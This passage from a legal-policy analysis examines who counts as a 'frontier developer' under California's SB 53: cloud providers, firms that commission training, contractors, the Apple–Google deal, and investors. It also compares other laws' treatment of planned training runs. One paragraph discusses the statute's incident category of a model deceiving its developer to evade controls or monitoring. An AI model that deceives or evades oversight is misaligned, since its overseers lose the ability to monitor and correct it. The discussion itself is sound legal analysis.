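The proposal does not appear to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not yet final, based on a copy from March 2025, and there is no sign of a final rule or formal withdrawal since. The requirement to report AI training was based on Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. The identity checks were based on Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which a later White House notice still lists without mentioning that it was revoked. Commerce might therefore be able to finalize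 the identity-check requirement, but it would need a new legal basis for the training reports.

Commerce has since regulated overseas data centres differently. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to export advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing capacity. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers remote access used to train models for those companies. Data centre operators can also need licences, even for chips they already have.

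The capacity limit is low. Commerce's measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so about 750 of the example's chips would reach the limit if their stated speed is for 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore does little to identify who is training a frontier model. It also doesn't cover a Californian start-up that rents chips in Oregon. WilmerHale questions whether Commerce has the authority for the whole rule, since the department had previously advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export.

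### Whether providers should have duties

The best argument for regulating providers is that there are few of them and they already measure their customers' use for billing. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its 2024 proposal would affect about 25 American providers, not counting resellers. Its upper estimate of 1,837 included every telecommunications reseller, most of which it expected to be unaffected. The bureau also believed that many providers already collected the identity information it wanted. A provider could alert the state to a newcomer's first frontier run during training, whereas under SB 53 the state may not learn of it until the model's release.

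Confidentiality is a serious objection, particularly when the provider also trains its own models. A laboratory that rents chips from Google would not want Google's staff to examine its training plans. The 2024 proposal was fairly restrained, since it covered the customer's identity and the existence of the run, but not code or data. But even the existence of a large run can be a valuable secret, and a provider that must judge whether its customer is training a frontier model has a reason to look more closely at the customer's work.

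Most companies that commented on an early version of the identity checks expected them to be a burden, and some doubted that they would stop customers determined to hide. The checks are likely to raise practical difficulties like those of the new export rule. The Bureau expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers and to treat missing information as a warning sign, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

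The hardest problem is a training run split between providers. If the start-up rents 25,000 chips from each of two providers, each provider's machines perform only 6 × 10^25 operations. Fenwick & West's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that advances in distributed training could let developers avoid rules based on individual clusters. The export rule partly addresses this by adding together "linked data centers" that share work, but two competing providers may not know they are serving the same run. The state could add up their reports only if it required reporting well below 10^26 operations, and it would then receive reports on many customers nowhere near the frontier.

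A narrower duty would avoid much of the burden. Providers could record which chips each large customer rented and when, keep the records for several years, and hand them over only when the Attorney General asked. They would not have to inspect anything or guess what a customer was planning, and the state could combine records from several providers once it had a particular developer in mind. The records would not help the state discover a developer it had never heard of, and they would not cover companies that train on their own chips.

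## Commissioned training: the firm that orders a run and the contractor that performs it

A company can order a frontier model without employing anyone who knows how to train one. Suppose Alder, an insurance company, wants its own general-purpose model and hires Birch, a firm that trains models for others. Alder specifies a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, supplies some of the data and pays. Birch writes the training code, launches the run on its own 50,000 chips, supervises it for 69 days and delivers the weights. Neither company has trained a frontier model before, and neither owns shares in the other.

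SB 53 has no separate term for the firm that orders a training run or the contractor that performs it. While the bill was pending, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that it "does not account for the complexity of the AI value chain", according to the California Legislature's September 2025 committee analysis. They were thinking mainly of firms that modify finished models. A commissioned run raises a similar problem, because the Act puts its duties on a "frontier developer" and each of the two companies has done only part of what that term describes.

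### Who trained and who initiated

Birch "has trained" the model in the ordinary sense, because its engineers ran the software that adjusted the weights. It also launched the main training job, which is the event that best fits "initiated".

Alder can claim to have initiated the training because nothing would have started without its order. Birch launched the run because a contract with Alder required it to. People often credit work to whoever ordered it. For example, a family that "built a house last year" usually hired a builder. If training starts at launch, then it was initiated at launch, but more than one company can have initiated it.

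The argument against counting Alder as a frontier developer is that the initiation clause has a purpose even if it doesn't cover customers, which is to cover developers whose training is unfinished. The Legislature also could have mentioned customers, since the EU's AI Act, adopted a year earlier, expressly covers a firm that has a model developed for it. SB 53 has no such wording.

### Who used the computing power

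The second condition is harder for Alder to meet. Birch ran the chips, so Birch used the computing power. Similarly, a homeowner who hires a builder does not normally use the builder's drill. Alder differs from a start-up that rents chips from a cloud provider, because the start-up's own engineers control what the chips do. The phrase "intends to use" does not clearly cover Alder either, because Alder intends Birch to use the computing power.

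The terms of the contract could change this. If Alder pays by the chip-hour, receives daily reports and can extend or stop the run, it has in effect bought computing power and the skill to operate it. If Alder instead pays a fixed fee for a model that passes certain tests, Birch chooses the size of the run, and Alder may never learn how many operations the run took. It is hard to see how Alder could have used, or intended to use, any particular amount of computing power.

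The enacted definition requires use of enough computing power. The committee staff's paraphrase would suit Alder better, because it refers to a person with "access to" that much.

On the wording alone, the most likely result is that only Birch is a frontier developer. A court that construed the Act liberally could reasonably find that both companies are, especially if Alder set the size of the run and could stop it. Counting only Alder would mean treating Birch as a mere instrument of its customer, which does not fit a firm that wrote the code and ran its own machines.

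Whether ordering work counts as using the computing power matters most when a company contracts out only part of the work. Suppose Alder pretrains a model in-house with 9 × 10^25 operations and hires Birch to do another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. If ordering the work counts, Alder's total is 1.2 × 10^26 and it is a frontier developer. Otherwise, neither company reaches the threshold. The state could argue that Birch acted as Alder's agent, but for that, Alder generally must have had the right to control how Birch worked. A contract that specifies only the result usually leaves the contractor independent.

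### Who publishes and who reports

Each possible outcome puts the main duties on different companies.

| | Only Birch is a frontier developer | Both are | Only Alder is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Birch, by the time it delivers the model | Birch by delivery, Alder by its own release | Alder, by its release; none if it keeps the model in-house |
| Incident during the run | Birch | Each company, once it discovers the incident | Alder, once it discovers the incident |
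| Incident after delivery | Birch, if it finds out and the model is still one of "its" models | Alder, and Birch on the same condition | Alder |
| Revenue that decides the tier | Birch's | Each company's own | Alder's |

(Both companies' affiliates count towards their revenue, as usual.)

The first column is based on the assumption that delivering the weights counts as deployment, because Alder is a separate company and therefore a "third party". Copies that Birch sends for testing during the run would not count. Birch might argue that Alder is a party to the project and so not a "third party". If a court agreed, delivery would not trigger a report. Alder's later release would not trigger one either, because Alder would not be a frontier developer. The public could then get a new frontier model with no transparency report, which is a good reason to reject Birch's argument.

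Treating delivery as deployment has an odd result too. Birch would have to publish a report even if Alder wanted the model only for its own staff, whereas a company that trained the same model for its own internal use would not have to. Birch would also have to ask Alder what the model is for before it could complete the report.

Incident reporting is a bigger problem, because the company required to report may not know about the incident. Once Alder is running the model, its staff will usually be the first to notice an incident. If only Birch is a frontier developer, the 15 days to report start when Birch discovers the incident, and Birch may never discover it. Alder could report voluntarily, since the state's reporting system is open to the public.

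The definition of a critical safety incident raises another difficulty, because one kind of incident is a model using deception "against the frontier developer" to get around that developer's controls or monitoring. If only Birch is the frontier developer, a model that deceives Alder's staff after delivery does not literally fit the definition. If only Alder is, neither does a model that deceives Birch's engineers during training, although a court could treat Birch's controls as Alder's because Birch was monitoring the run on Alder's behalf. If both companies are frontier developers, the definition covers deception of either.

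Outsourcing can also keep a rich company's model out of the upper tier. A contract does not normally make Alder an affiliate of Birch, so if only Birch is a frontier developer, Alder's revenue does not count. An insurer with revenue of $50 billion could order a model from a young training firm, and no one would have to publish a safety framework or risk the Act's civil penalty. If the training firm succeeds, though, it might enter the upper tier itself. The run in the example takes about 83 million chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, the chips alone would cost about $207 million, so three such contracts in one calendar year would bring Birch's revenue above $500 million and put it in the upper tier the next year.

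### What a contract can change

Alder and Birch cannot choose by contract which of them is the frontier developer. SB 53 has no procedure for transferring a duty, and section 3513 of California's Civil Code provides that "a law established for a public reason cannot be contravened by a private agreement". The two firms can still agree on who drafts a report, who pays for it and who compensates whom if something goes wrong. But if Birch has a duty to report incidents, and Alder promises to file the reports and forgets, Birch has still broken the law. Birch's remedy is to sue Alder for breach of contract.

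The Act gives way to a frontier developer's contract with a federal body where the two strictly conflict. If Birch's customer were the Defense Department and the contract barred Birch from publishing anything about the model, Birch would probably not owe a transparency report. The California Legislature wrote this exception only for federal contracts, which suggests that private contracts do not override the Act.

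A private contract can still get information to the company that needs it. Birch could require Alder to tell it about any serious incident within a day, and Alder could require the same of Birch during the run. They would also need to discuss confidentiality, because the Act lets a frontier developer redact its own trade secrets from a published report but does not mention a customer's. If Alder's plans for the model are secret and only Birch is a frontier developer, Birch may have no clear right to withhold them.

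The contract is also good evidence of what each company intended. A clause that fixes the number of operations is almost as informative as the run's configuration file, and the clause exists before training starts.

### Other ways of dividing the work

Suppose instead that Alder owns the 50,000 chips. Its staff choose the model's size, prepare the data and decide when to stop, while Birch sends twenty engineers who follow Alder's instructions. Alder is then probably the only frontier developer, even if one of Birch's engineers types the command that starts the run, because that engineer is acting for Alder. As with managed cloud training, the most useful test is who decides the size of the run and when it ends. If Birch makes those decisions, it has trained the model and used the computing power, even though Alder owns the chips.

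Many suppliers sell data or build training environments but never adjust a model's weights. A training environment is a simulated task, such as repairing a faulty program, that a model attempts during reinforcement learning while software scores the results. A firm that sells only data or environments has not trained anything, and supplying materials for a run is quite different from initiating it.

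The position is slightly less clear if the supplier hosts the environments on its own servers, because its machines do some of the arithmetic in the training loop. But the amounts are small. A hundred thousand servers, each sustaining 10^12 operations a second, would need about 32 years to reach 10^26 operations. A supplier that generates data with a large model of its own might use much more, though it is doubtful that this counts as computing power used "to train" the customer's model.

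Testing firms are easier to classify because they study a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Their work may appear in a large developer's transparency report, but the Act imposes no duties on them.

A company that licenses a finished model has not commissioned its training. If Birch trained the model for its own purposes and Alder later bought access, Birch alone initiated the run. Alder's status then depends only on any training it adds and on whether Birch's operations count towards Alder's total.

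A firm can also place an order in the middle of a run. Suppose Birch is on day 40 of a run planned at 8 × 10^25 operations when Alder pays it to continue to 1.2 × 10^26. Alder did not initiate the original run, but without its money the model would have stayed below the threshold. Alder arguably initiated the extra training, though it would still have to meet the condition about using computing power.

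### Apple and Google

Apple's arrangement with Google shows how hard it can be to tell a commissioned run from a licence or a cloud rental. In a joint statement on 12 January, the two companies announced a multi-year collaboration (Google, 2026). They said that the next generation of Apple's foundation models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". They did not say who would train those models, or that Apple had ordered a training run.

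In June, Apple introduced five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and described the training as its own work. It said it had greatly expanded pretraining on cloud TPUs, chips that Google designs and rents out, and had then done fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, told reporters that training for four of the five models used proprietary data and that outputs from Gemini helped refine them, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). On this account, Apple was a cloud customer that also distilled from Google's models. Apple would be the frontier developer of any of the five whose own training took more than 10^26 operations.

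The question remains open for two reasons. Apple says that all five models shared "a common initial foundation" but does not say where it came from, and the January statement suggests that it may have been a Gemini model. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers, but that does not rule out an unreleased version of Gemini. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) also summarised a report by The Information that Google had given Apple complete access to Gemini in Google's data centres, including the ability to edit it.

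It is also unclear how AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the most capable of the five, was trained, because Subramanya's description of the training covered only the other four. He said that Cloud Pro's quality was similar to that of Google's frontier models. It runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud.

If Google trained the shared foundation because Apple ordered it, Google is in Birch's position and Apple is in Alder's. If Google had already trained the foundation for its own purposes, Apple did not commission that training, and Apple's status depends on how much training Apple added and whether Google's operations also count. The public statements best fit the possibility that Apple did the training, but they do not rule out either alternative.

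They also give no totals for computing power. The smallest of the five models has 3 billion parameters, so by the usual formula it would have to train on about 5.6 × 10^15 tokens to reach the threshold, roughly 185 times as many as Kimi K2.5. Its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations, unless the shared foundation was a much larger model whose training also counts. Cloud Pro is the most likely of the five to exceed the threshold, but Apple has not published its size.

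Google's own models almost certainly make it a frontier developer regardless of its work for Apple, so the deal matters mainly for Apple's status. Apple's revenue is far above $500 million, so if it is a frontier developer, it is a large one and must publish a safety framework as well as transparency reports. If Google alone counted as the developer of Cloud Pro, Google would have to publish the transparency report when it made the model available to Apple, even though Apple decides what the model is for.

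### Rules that name the responsible company

American rules on drug trials have long covered the same division of work. Part 312 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines a sponsor as a person who "takes responsibility for and initiates a clinical investigation". The sponsor, often a drug company, generally leaves the trial itself to doctors called investigators, and may hire a contract research organisation to design the study or monitor it.

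The sponsor may transfer any or all of its obligations to the contract research organisation, but only in writing. If it transfers only some of them, the document must describe each one, and the sponsor keeps any obligation left out. The contractor must then follow the rules for the obligations it has accepted, and it faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor if it does not. Under international guidelines that the Food and Drug Administration has adopted, the sponsor remains ultimately responsible for the quality and integrity of the trial data.

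Under a rule like this, Alder would be the sponsor. Birch would take on incident reporting during the run only if the contract required it, and neither could later claim to have thought the other was responsible. The definition also shows that "initiates" can describe a company that orders work and leaves others to do it, which gives some support to the view that Alder initiated the training. That support is limited because the drug rule, unlike SB 53, pairs the word with taking responsibility and states separately that the sponsor does not usually conduct the trial.

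California could not copy the transfer rule unchanged. A drug sponsor must apply to the agency before it tests a new drug on people, and the application names the contract research organisation and lists the duties transferred to it, so the agency knows whom to ask. A frontier developer files nothing before training, so the state would not know about a transfer unless the companies had to publish it or report it to the state. A rich company might also transfer its duties to a contractor with little money to pay a penalty. Keeping the customer responsible as well would reduce that risk.

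The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. In a case much like Alder's, where one company has another develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, the European Commission's guidelines treat the first company as the provider. When a collaboration or consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator but can be the consortium itself, and the Commission expects to decide case by case.

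The EU definition is easier to apply than California's because anyone can see whose name is on a product. If Apple commissioned a model from Google and released it under its own name, Apple would be the provider. The definition alone does not settle the case where Apple started from an existing Gemini model. Apple would then become the provider of a new model only if its changes were large enough under the Commission's one-third rule.

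A definition based on release suits duties that arise at release, but it works less well during training, when no company has placed the model on the market and the contractor knows most about what is happening. The AI Act can require notice before training ends, so someone may have to identify the provider early. SB 53 covers training from its first day and protects employees during it, so a customer-only rule would leave out the firm whose staff are training the model. The drug-trial approach seems to fit California better, as long as the contractor also has some duties that no contract can remove, such as reporting incidents on its own machines.

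### People hired to work on a run

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have protected many of these people. According to the California Legislature's committee analysis of that version, "employee" included independent contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and people supplied by a labour contractor, if their work involved assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risk. A separate clause would have covered outside firms that supplied goods or services for the same purpose. A developer could not have used a contract to stop such a firm, or its employees, from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation to the Attorney General.

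The September amendments removed both protections. The committee staff noted that this would leave outside auditors and outside red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, unprotected. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told San Francisco Public Press (*California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*) that legislators had "winnowed down" the provisions to certain people in certain parts of an AI company. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticised the limits on which workers are covered. The loss matters because AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out.

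Some people a company calls contractors may legally be employees. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue this in court. The argument is stronger in California than it would be in many states because the whistleblower rules are in the state's Labor Code. That code generally presumes that a paid worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves three things: the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in that kind of work. An AI company would find it hard to prove that testing its models was outside its usual business. However, the code has exceptions for some professionals and for genuine dealings between businesses, so a testing company with many clients would probably remain a contractor.

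People on a contractor's payroll can have two employers. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) mentions California's broad definitions of "employee" and its rules on joint employers, and advises AI developers to check that their contractors' and service providers' practices are compliant. The twenty engineers who take daily instructions from Alder's staff have a much better claim to be Alder's employees than the engineers who work in Birch's offices under Birch's managers.

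A safety engineer at Birch might believe on day 50 that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. If Birch is a frontier developer, she is one of its covered employees and can report the danger even if nobody has broken the law. If only Alder is a frontier developer, she probably has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects her from retaliation by Birch if she reports a violation, and courts have applied it to reports about companies other than the employer. But it does not protect her if she reports a danger that breaks no law, and such dangers may be common in AI.

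She could also point out that SB 53 defines a covered employee as "an employee" responsible for certain risks, without specifying whose employee. Read literally, the Act might prohibit Alder, as the frontier developer, from entering into a contract that silences Birch's safety staff. The bill's history is strong evidence against this reading, because the deleted clause on outside suppliers would have done exactly that. Even under this reading, the Act would not stop Birch from dismissing her for reporting a danger.

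Birch itself has even less protection. If it reports Alder to the Attorney General and Alder cancels the contract in response, the whistleblower rules give Birch no claim, because a company is not an employee. A small testing firm that depends on one or two AI developers for most of its income therefore has a strong reason to stay quiet. The proposal from Newsom's panel to protect contractors would help such firms only if it covered organisations as well as individuals, as the July bill did.

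## Investors and other funders

Investors, lenders and grant-makers usually fund a laboratory's work without ordering a particular model, unlike Alder, the insurer, which paid for a specific one. Suppose Cedar, a laboratory with $5 million in revenue, plans its first frontier run, which will use 1.2 × 10^26 operations on 50,000 chips rented for about $207 million. Cedar raises the money from Elm, an investment fund. Cedar's own engineers launch and supervise the run, so Cedar is a frontier developer. Whether Elm is one too depends on what control it got in return for its money.

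### Money without control

SB 53 does not cover Elm if it only bought shares or made an ordinary loan or grant. Elm has not trained a model, and giving a company money does not start a training run, especially when the company could spend the money on something else. Elm has not used any computing power either. To cover Elm, a court would have to stretch both "initiated" and "used" to include funding.

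Covering every funder would also have absurd results. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026. If paying for training were enough, anyone who bought newly issued shares that day could be a frontier developer, and would remain one after selling them.

No lawyer or scholar seems to have published an opinion on whether SB 53 covers funders, so the rest of this section applies the law's wording to arrangements that the Legislature may never have considered.

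### From shareholder to parent company

The table ranks five arrangements by the funder's control over whether a run happens, when it happens and how large it is.

| Arrangement | What the funder controls | Is the funder a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares without votes, or an ordinary loan or grant | Only the amount of money | No |
| Payment in computing credits | A ceiling on the size of the run, and perhaps a deadline | No |
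| Money released when a run begins | The terms of the offer; more if it can withhold later payments | Probably not |
| Right to approve large runs | Can stop, delay or shrink a run, but not start one | Probably not |
| Parent that sets its subsidiary's training plan | Whether, when and how large | Probably, if it directs the particular run |

Lichtenberg reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, stakes worth about $308 billion together at the offering price, and that none of these shares carries a vote. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board and cannot send an observer.

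Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that gives a company formed by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Another class of shares lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elect most of the board. Neither class has any economic rights. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The terms GIC negotiated do not appear to be public, but it cannot outvote the founders' company.

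A backer without votes can still have influence if it also supplies the chips. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may prioritize their own computing needs or those of Anthropic's competitors. A late delivery could delay a training run by months, but a backer that causes such a delay does not thereby initiate the run.

**Computing credits** limit what a laboratory can do with an investment. If Elm were a cloud company and paid for its shares with 60 million chip-hours, Cedar could perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, but would need about 69 million chip-hours to reach 10^26. Elm would therefore have limited the computing power it supplied, but Cedar could still use the chips for one large model, several small ones or none. Credits that Cedar could spend only on a model of a specified size would make Elm more like a customer ordering a model.

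Broadcom's financing of Anthropic is this kind of restricted loan. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes (promises to repay later) as payment for chips it leases to an Anthropic subsidiary. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt, and Anthropic can never draw them as cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The loan can therefore pay only for chips, but this restriction does not determine which models Anthropic trains on them.

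Anthropic's cloud contracts leave it similar freedom, because they commit it to the same spending whether or not it trains another model. It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage", as Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus.

A public computing grant works like credits. If the state built CalCompute, the public cluster proposed in SB 53, and gave Cedar time on it, Cedar would still be the one training the model, even if the state had chosen its proposal over others.

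**Money released at launch** looks more like starting a run. Suppose a contract requires Elm to pay Cedar $100 million within five days of the main job's launch. Cedar might never have launched without that promise, but after they sign, Cedar decides whether to launch, and Elm has to pay if it does. The contract is also good evidence of what Cedar intends, especially if it specifies the run's size.

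Elm has more control if it can withhold a later payment. Suppose Elm decides on day 40, after about 6.9 × 10^25 operations, whether to pay for the rest of the run. Cedar might argue that it does not intend to pass the threshold until Elm agrees to pay. That argument is weak if the run will continue by default, but stronger if Cedar has set the run to stop on day 40 unless the payment arrives.

Publicly reported financing deals use conditions like these, but the known conditions concern computing capacity, revenue or stock market listings, not training runs. Amazon agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion. NDTV Profit says each instalment depends on Anthropic reaching a computing-capacity milestone, while capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reads Amazon's quarterly report as tying the loan to Amazon's own deliveries of computing power. If the second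 reading is right, Amazon partly controls when the money becomes available. Rijo found that the published agreements omit the capacity figures, so outsiders cannot work out how large a training run each milestone would allow. Anthropic can also use the same chips to answer customers' questions instead of training models.

Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI at first and up to $35 billion later, on conditions that could concern training. According to GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works*, Amazon must pay the rest if OpenAI goes public, or within five business days of a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition the companies have kept secret. Before the deal was signed, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the money might depend on OpenAI reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI),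 roughly AI with human-level abilities. GeekWire took a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a sign that it does not: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But Altman was talking about deals that end when AGI is reached, whereas Amazon's condition would release money. Even if the secret event is a training milestone, Amazon would only have to pay when OpenAI reached it.

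**An approval right** lets a funder stop a training run. Suppose Cedar needs Elm's consent for any run that costs more than $100 million. Elm can block the run or insist on a smaller one, but it cannot make Cedar train anything. If Elm consents, it has not initiated the run, just as a city that grants a building permit has not started the building.

However, Elm's consent could determine when Cedar becomes a frontier developer. If Elm has approved only 8 × 10^25 operations when the run starts, and approves the remaining 4 × 10^25 on day 40, Cedar probably first intends to pass the threshold on day 40. The minutes of Elm's investment committee would be important evidence. NDTV Profit's summary of Amazon's terms mentions no right to approve Anthropic's training runs, but Anthropic redacted large parts of its commercial agreements, so the public cannot rule out such a right.

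**A parent company** can have complete control over its subsidiary. Suppose Elm owns all of Cedar, and Elm's directors decide that Cedar will start a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations in March. Elm has a much weaker argument that it isn't a frontier developer, because Cedar may be acting as its agent. If so, Cedar's use of the chips counts as Elm's too, and both are frontier developers.

*United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) suggests where to draw the line between ordinary ownership and control of a run. The Supreme Court held that a parent company does not itself "operate" its subsidiary's factory under federal pollution law merely by monitoring the subsidiary's performance and supervising its budget. The parent must manage or direct operations specifically related to pollution. By analogy, Elm would not be a frontier developer merely because it approved Cedar's annual budget, but it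 probably would be if its own staff set the size of the run and ordered the launch. The case does not bind a court reading SB 53, whose wording is different, but it addresses the same problem.

A lender can also gain control when a borrower runs out of money. Suppose Elm lent Cedar the $207 million, with Cedar's shares and weights as security, and Cedar defaults on day 40. If Elm takes the shares and lets Cedar finish the run, Cedar is still the same company and its total computing power used keeps rising. If Elm takes only the weights and has its own staff finish the model, Elm adds about 5.1 × 10^25 operations. If only a person's own use counts, the finished model would be a frontier model but neither company would be a frontier developer, because Elm has not used enough computing power and Cedar no longer intends to.

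### When the funder's revenue counts

Elm can change Cedar's duties without being a frontier developer itself. If Elm controls Cedar, the two are affiliates, and their revenues count together. Suppose Elm holds 60% of the votes, runs Cedar's business in the ordinary way and had $2 billion in revenue last year. Cedar is then a large frontier developer from the day it starts its training run, even though its own revenue is only $5 million. Elm has no duties, and any penalty would fall on Cedar.

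A laboratory controlled by an investment fund can be in the upper tier even if the fund has little revenue of its own, because the revenue of other companies the fund controls also counts. The control can be indirect, "through one or more intermediaries", according to the text that CounselStack reproduces. If Elm also controls a supermarket chain with $3 billion in sales, those sales count towards Cedar's total. If a sovereign fund controlled a laboratory, the revenue of its country's state airline or oil company might count too, provided a court accepted that a foreign government is a "person".

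The Act does not specify what happens when a funder gains control partway through a year. Suppose Elm takes control in June 2027. If Elm's 2026 revenue counts because Elm is now an affiliate, Cedar moves to the upper tier immediately. If only companies that were affiliates in 2026 count, the purchase has no effect until at least January 2028. The wording fits the first reading slightly better, because the test is whether a developer "together with its affiliates" had the revenue, with no condition on when they became affiliates.

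Approval rights make control harder to judge. A funder that can only veto expensive training runs probably does not control Cedar, because Cedar's managers still decide everything else, but it might if it could also set the budget and replace the chief executive.

Votes matter more than the size of the investment. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic would rise to 23.6% if Amazon converted all its notes into shares, but it would still have no vote. This doesn't affect Anthropic's tier, since Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. But a young laboratory with the same terms would stay in the lower tier even if one of the world's richest companies had paid for its whole training run. An investor could keep it there by taking shares without votes.

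### Should the law cover funders?

The argument for covering funders is strongest when the laboratory has no money left. Cedar might spend everything it raised on chips and be unable to pay a penalty or keep its safety staff. Elm would lose its investment but would not normally have to pay Cedar's penalties, unless a court disregarded the separation between the two companies. Elm may also be the only outsider that knows the planned size of the run before it starts, so requiring it to notify the state would impose little burden.

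A passive investor could not carry out most of the Act's duties. It cannot test the model or discover an incident, and if the investor and the developer both had to report, each might assume that the other had done so. The cost of extra duties would also fall mainly on newcomers, because established companies can pay for more of their training from revenue.

Supervision by a funder that competes with the developer would raise the same confidentiality problem as supervision by cloud providers. Anthropic's prospectus already warns that Amazon and Google may learn things about its business that help them compete with it.

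A broad rule could make training less safe. If holding a veto over large training runs made an investor a frontier developer, cautious investors would give up their vetoes, and laboratories would lose an outside check.

Lenders faced a similar problem under the federal pollution law that the Supreme Court applied in *Bestfoods*. In 1990 an appeals court suggested that a lender could be liable for a borrower's waste if it was involved enough that it could influence how the borrower disposed of the waste. In 1996 Congress clarified that a lender is liable only if it actually participates in management, and that an unused right to control the site is not enough. California could adopt a similar rule that covers funders that set the size of a training run or order its launch, but not those that only supply money or hold a veto. The rule would also need to protect funders that use a veto to stop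 a dangerous run.

Regulating companies by their spending would not solve the problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not discuss investors, and their $1 billion sample clause depends on who "has spent" the money on AI research. An investor that buys $1.2 billion of a laboratory's shares has spent the money on shares. The laboratory then spends it on research, so the clause most naturally covers only the laboratory. It is less clear whom the clause covers if the investor pays the laboratory's chip bills directly.

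A rule based on control would be more precise but harder to check. Goodwin notes that when the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider how complex they are to apply and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The contracts that would show who controls a training run are often secret, so the state would need the power to inspect them confidentially.

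## How other laws cover planned or unfinished training

SB 53 covers an unfinished run once the developer has started it and intends to take it past 10^26 operations. A company that has only planned a run has no duties yet. Other lawmakers have chosen to start coverage at different points, some before training starts and some only after it ends. The difference often depends on a single verb or its tense.

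### Early rules that covered plans

The 10^26 figure in most American rules comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" certain powerful models, including on their "ongoing or planned activities". A company could therefore have had to report a training run it had not begun. The word "demonstrating" suggests that the company had to show its intent through some action, such as reserving chips or announcing the project. The order has since been revoked, but the threshold is still in use. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's note, points out that Illinois chose the same one.

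In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for regular reporting under the order, but never finalised it. (This was separate from the January 2024 proposal on cloud customers.) American companies would have had to tell the Bureau every quarter whether they had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The six-month window is easier to apply than "demonstrating an intent", because a company can ignore a run it hopes to attempt in two years. The proposal left open how firm a plan had to be, but quarterly reporting makes that less important, because a company that wrongly left out a run as too tentative would have to include it in the next report.

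Both of these federal measures required only reporting. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, "before beginning to initially train" a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The bill's other duties would have applied later. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) describes risk assessments and safeguards, subject to outside audits, that developers would have had to complete before release.

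A duty that applies before training has to depend on a forecast, because the developer has not yet performed any of the operations. SB 1047 addressed this in its cost test by pricing computing power at market rates at the start of training. A developer could then work out on the first day whether its planned run would meet the test, even if prices later fell.

### New York's three versions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, has treated planned training in three different ways in about a year.

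The bill that the New York State Assembly printed in March 2025 put most of its duties on a "large developer", a company that had already trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing power for such models. A separate clause covered newcomers, meaning anyone who "sets out to train" a frontier model that, "if completed as planned", would make them a large developer. Before training, a newcomer had to adopt a written safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General. The protocol could leave out the sections on how the company would test the model, which did not exist yet.

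This is the clearest wording in any of the American texts. The phrase "if completed as planned" makes it explicit that the intended model counts. SB 53 leaves this unclear because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with enough operations. "Sets out" is vague, but this matters little because the protocol was due before training. A company that had published one before training began would have complied, no matter when it had set out.

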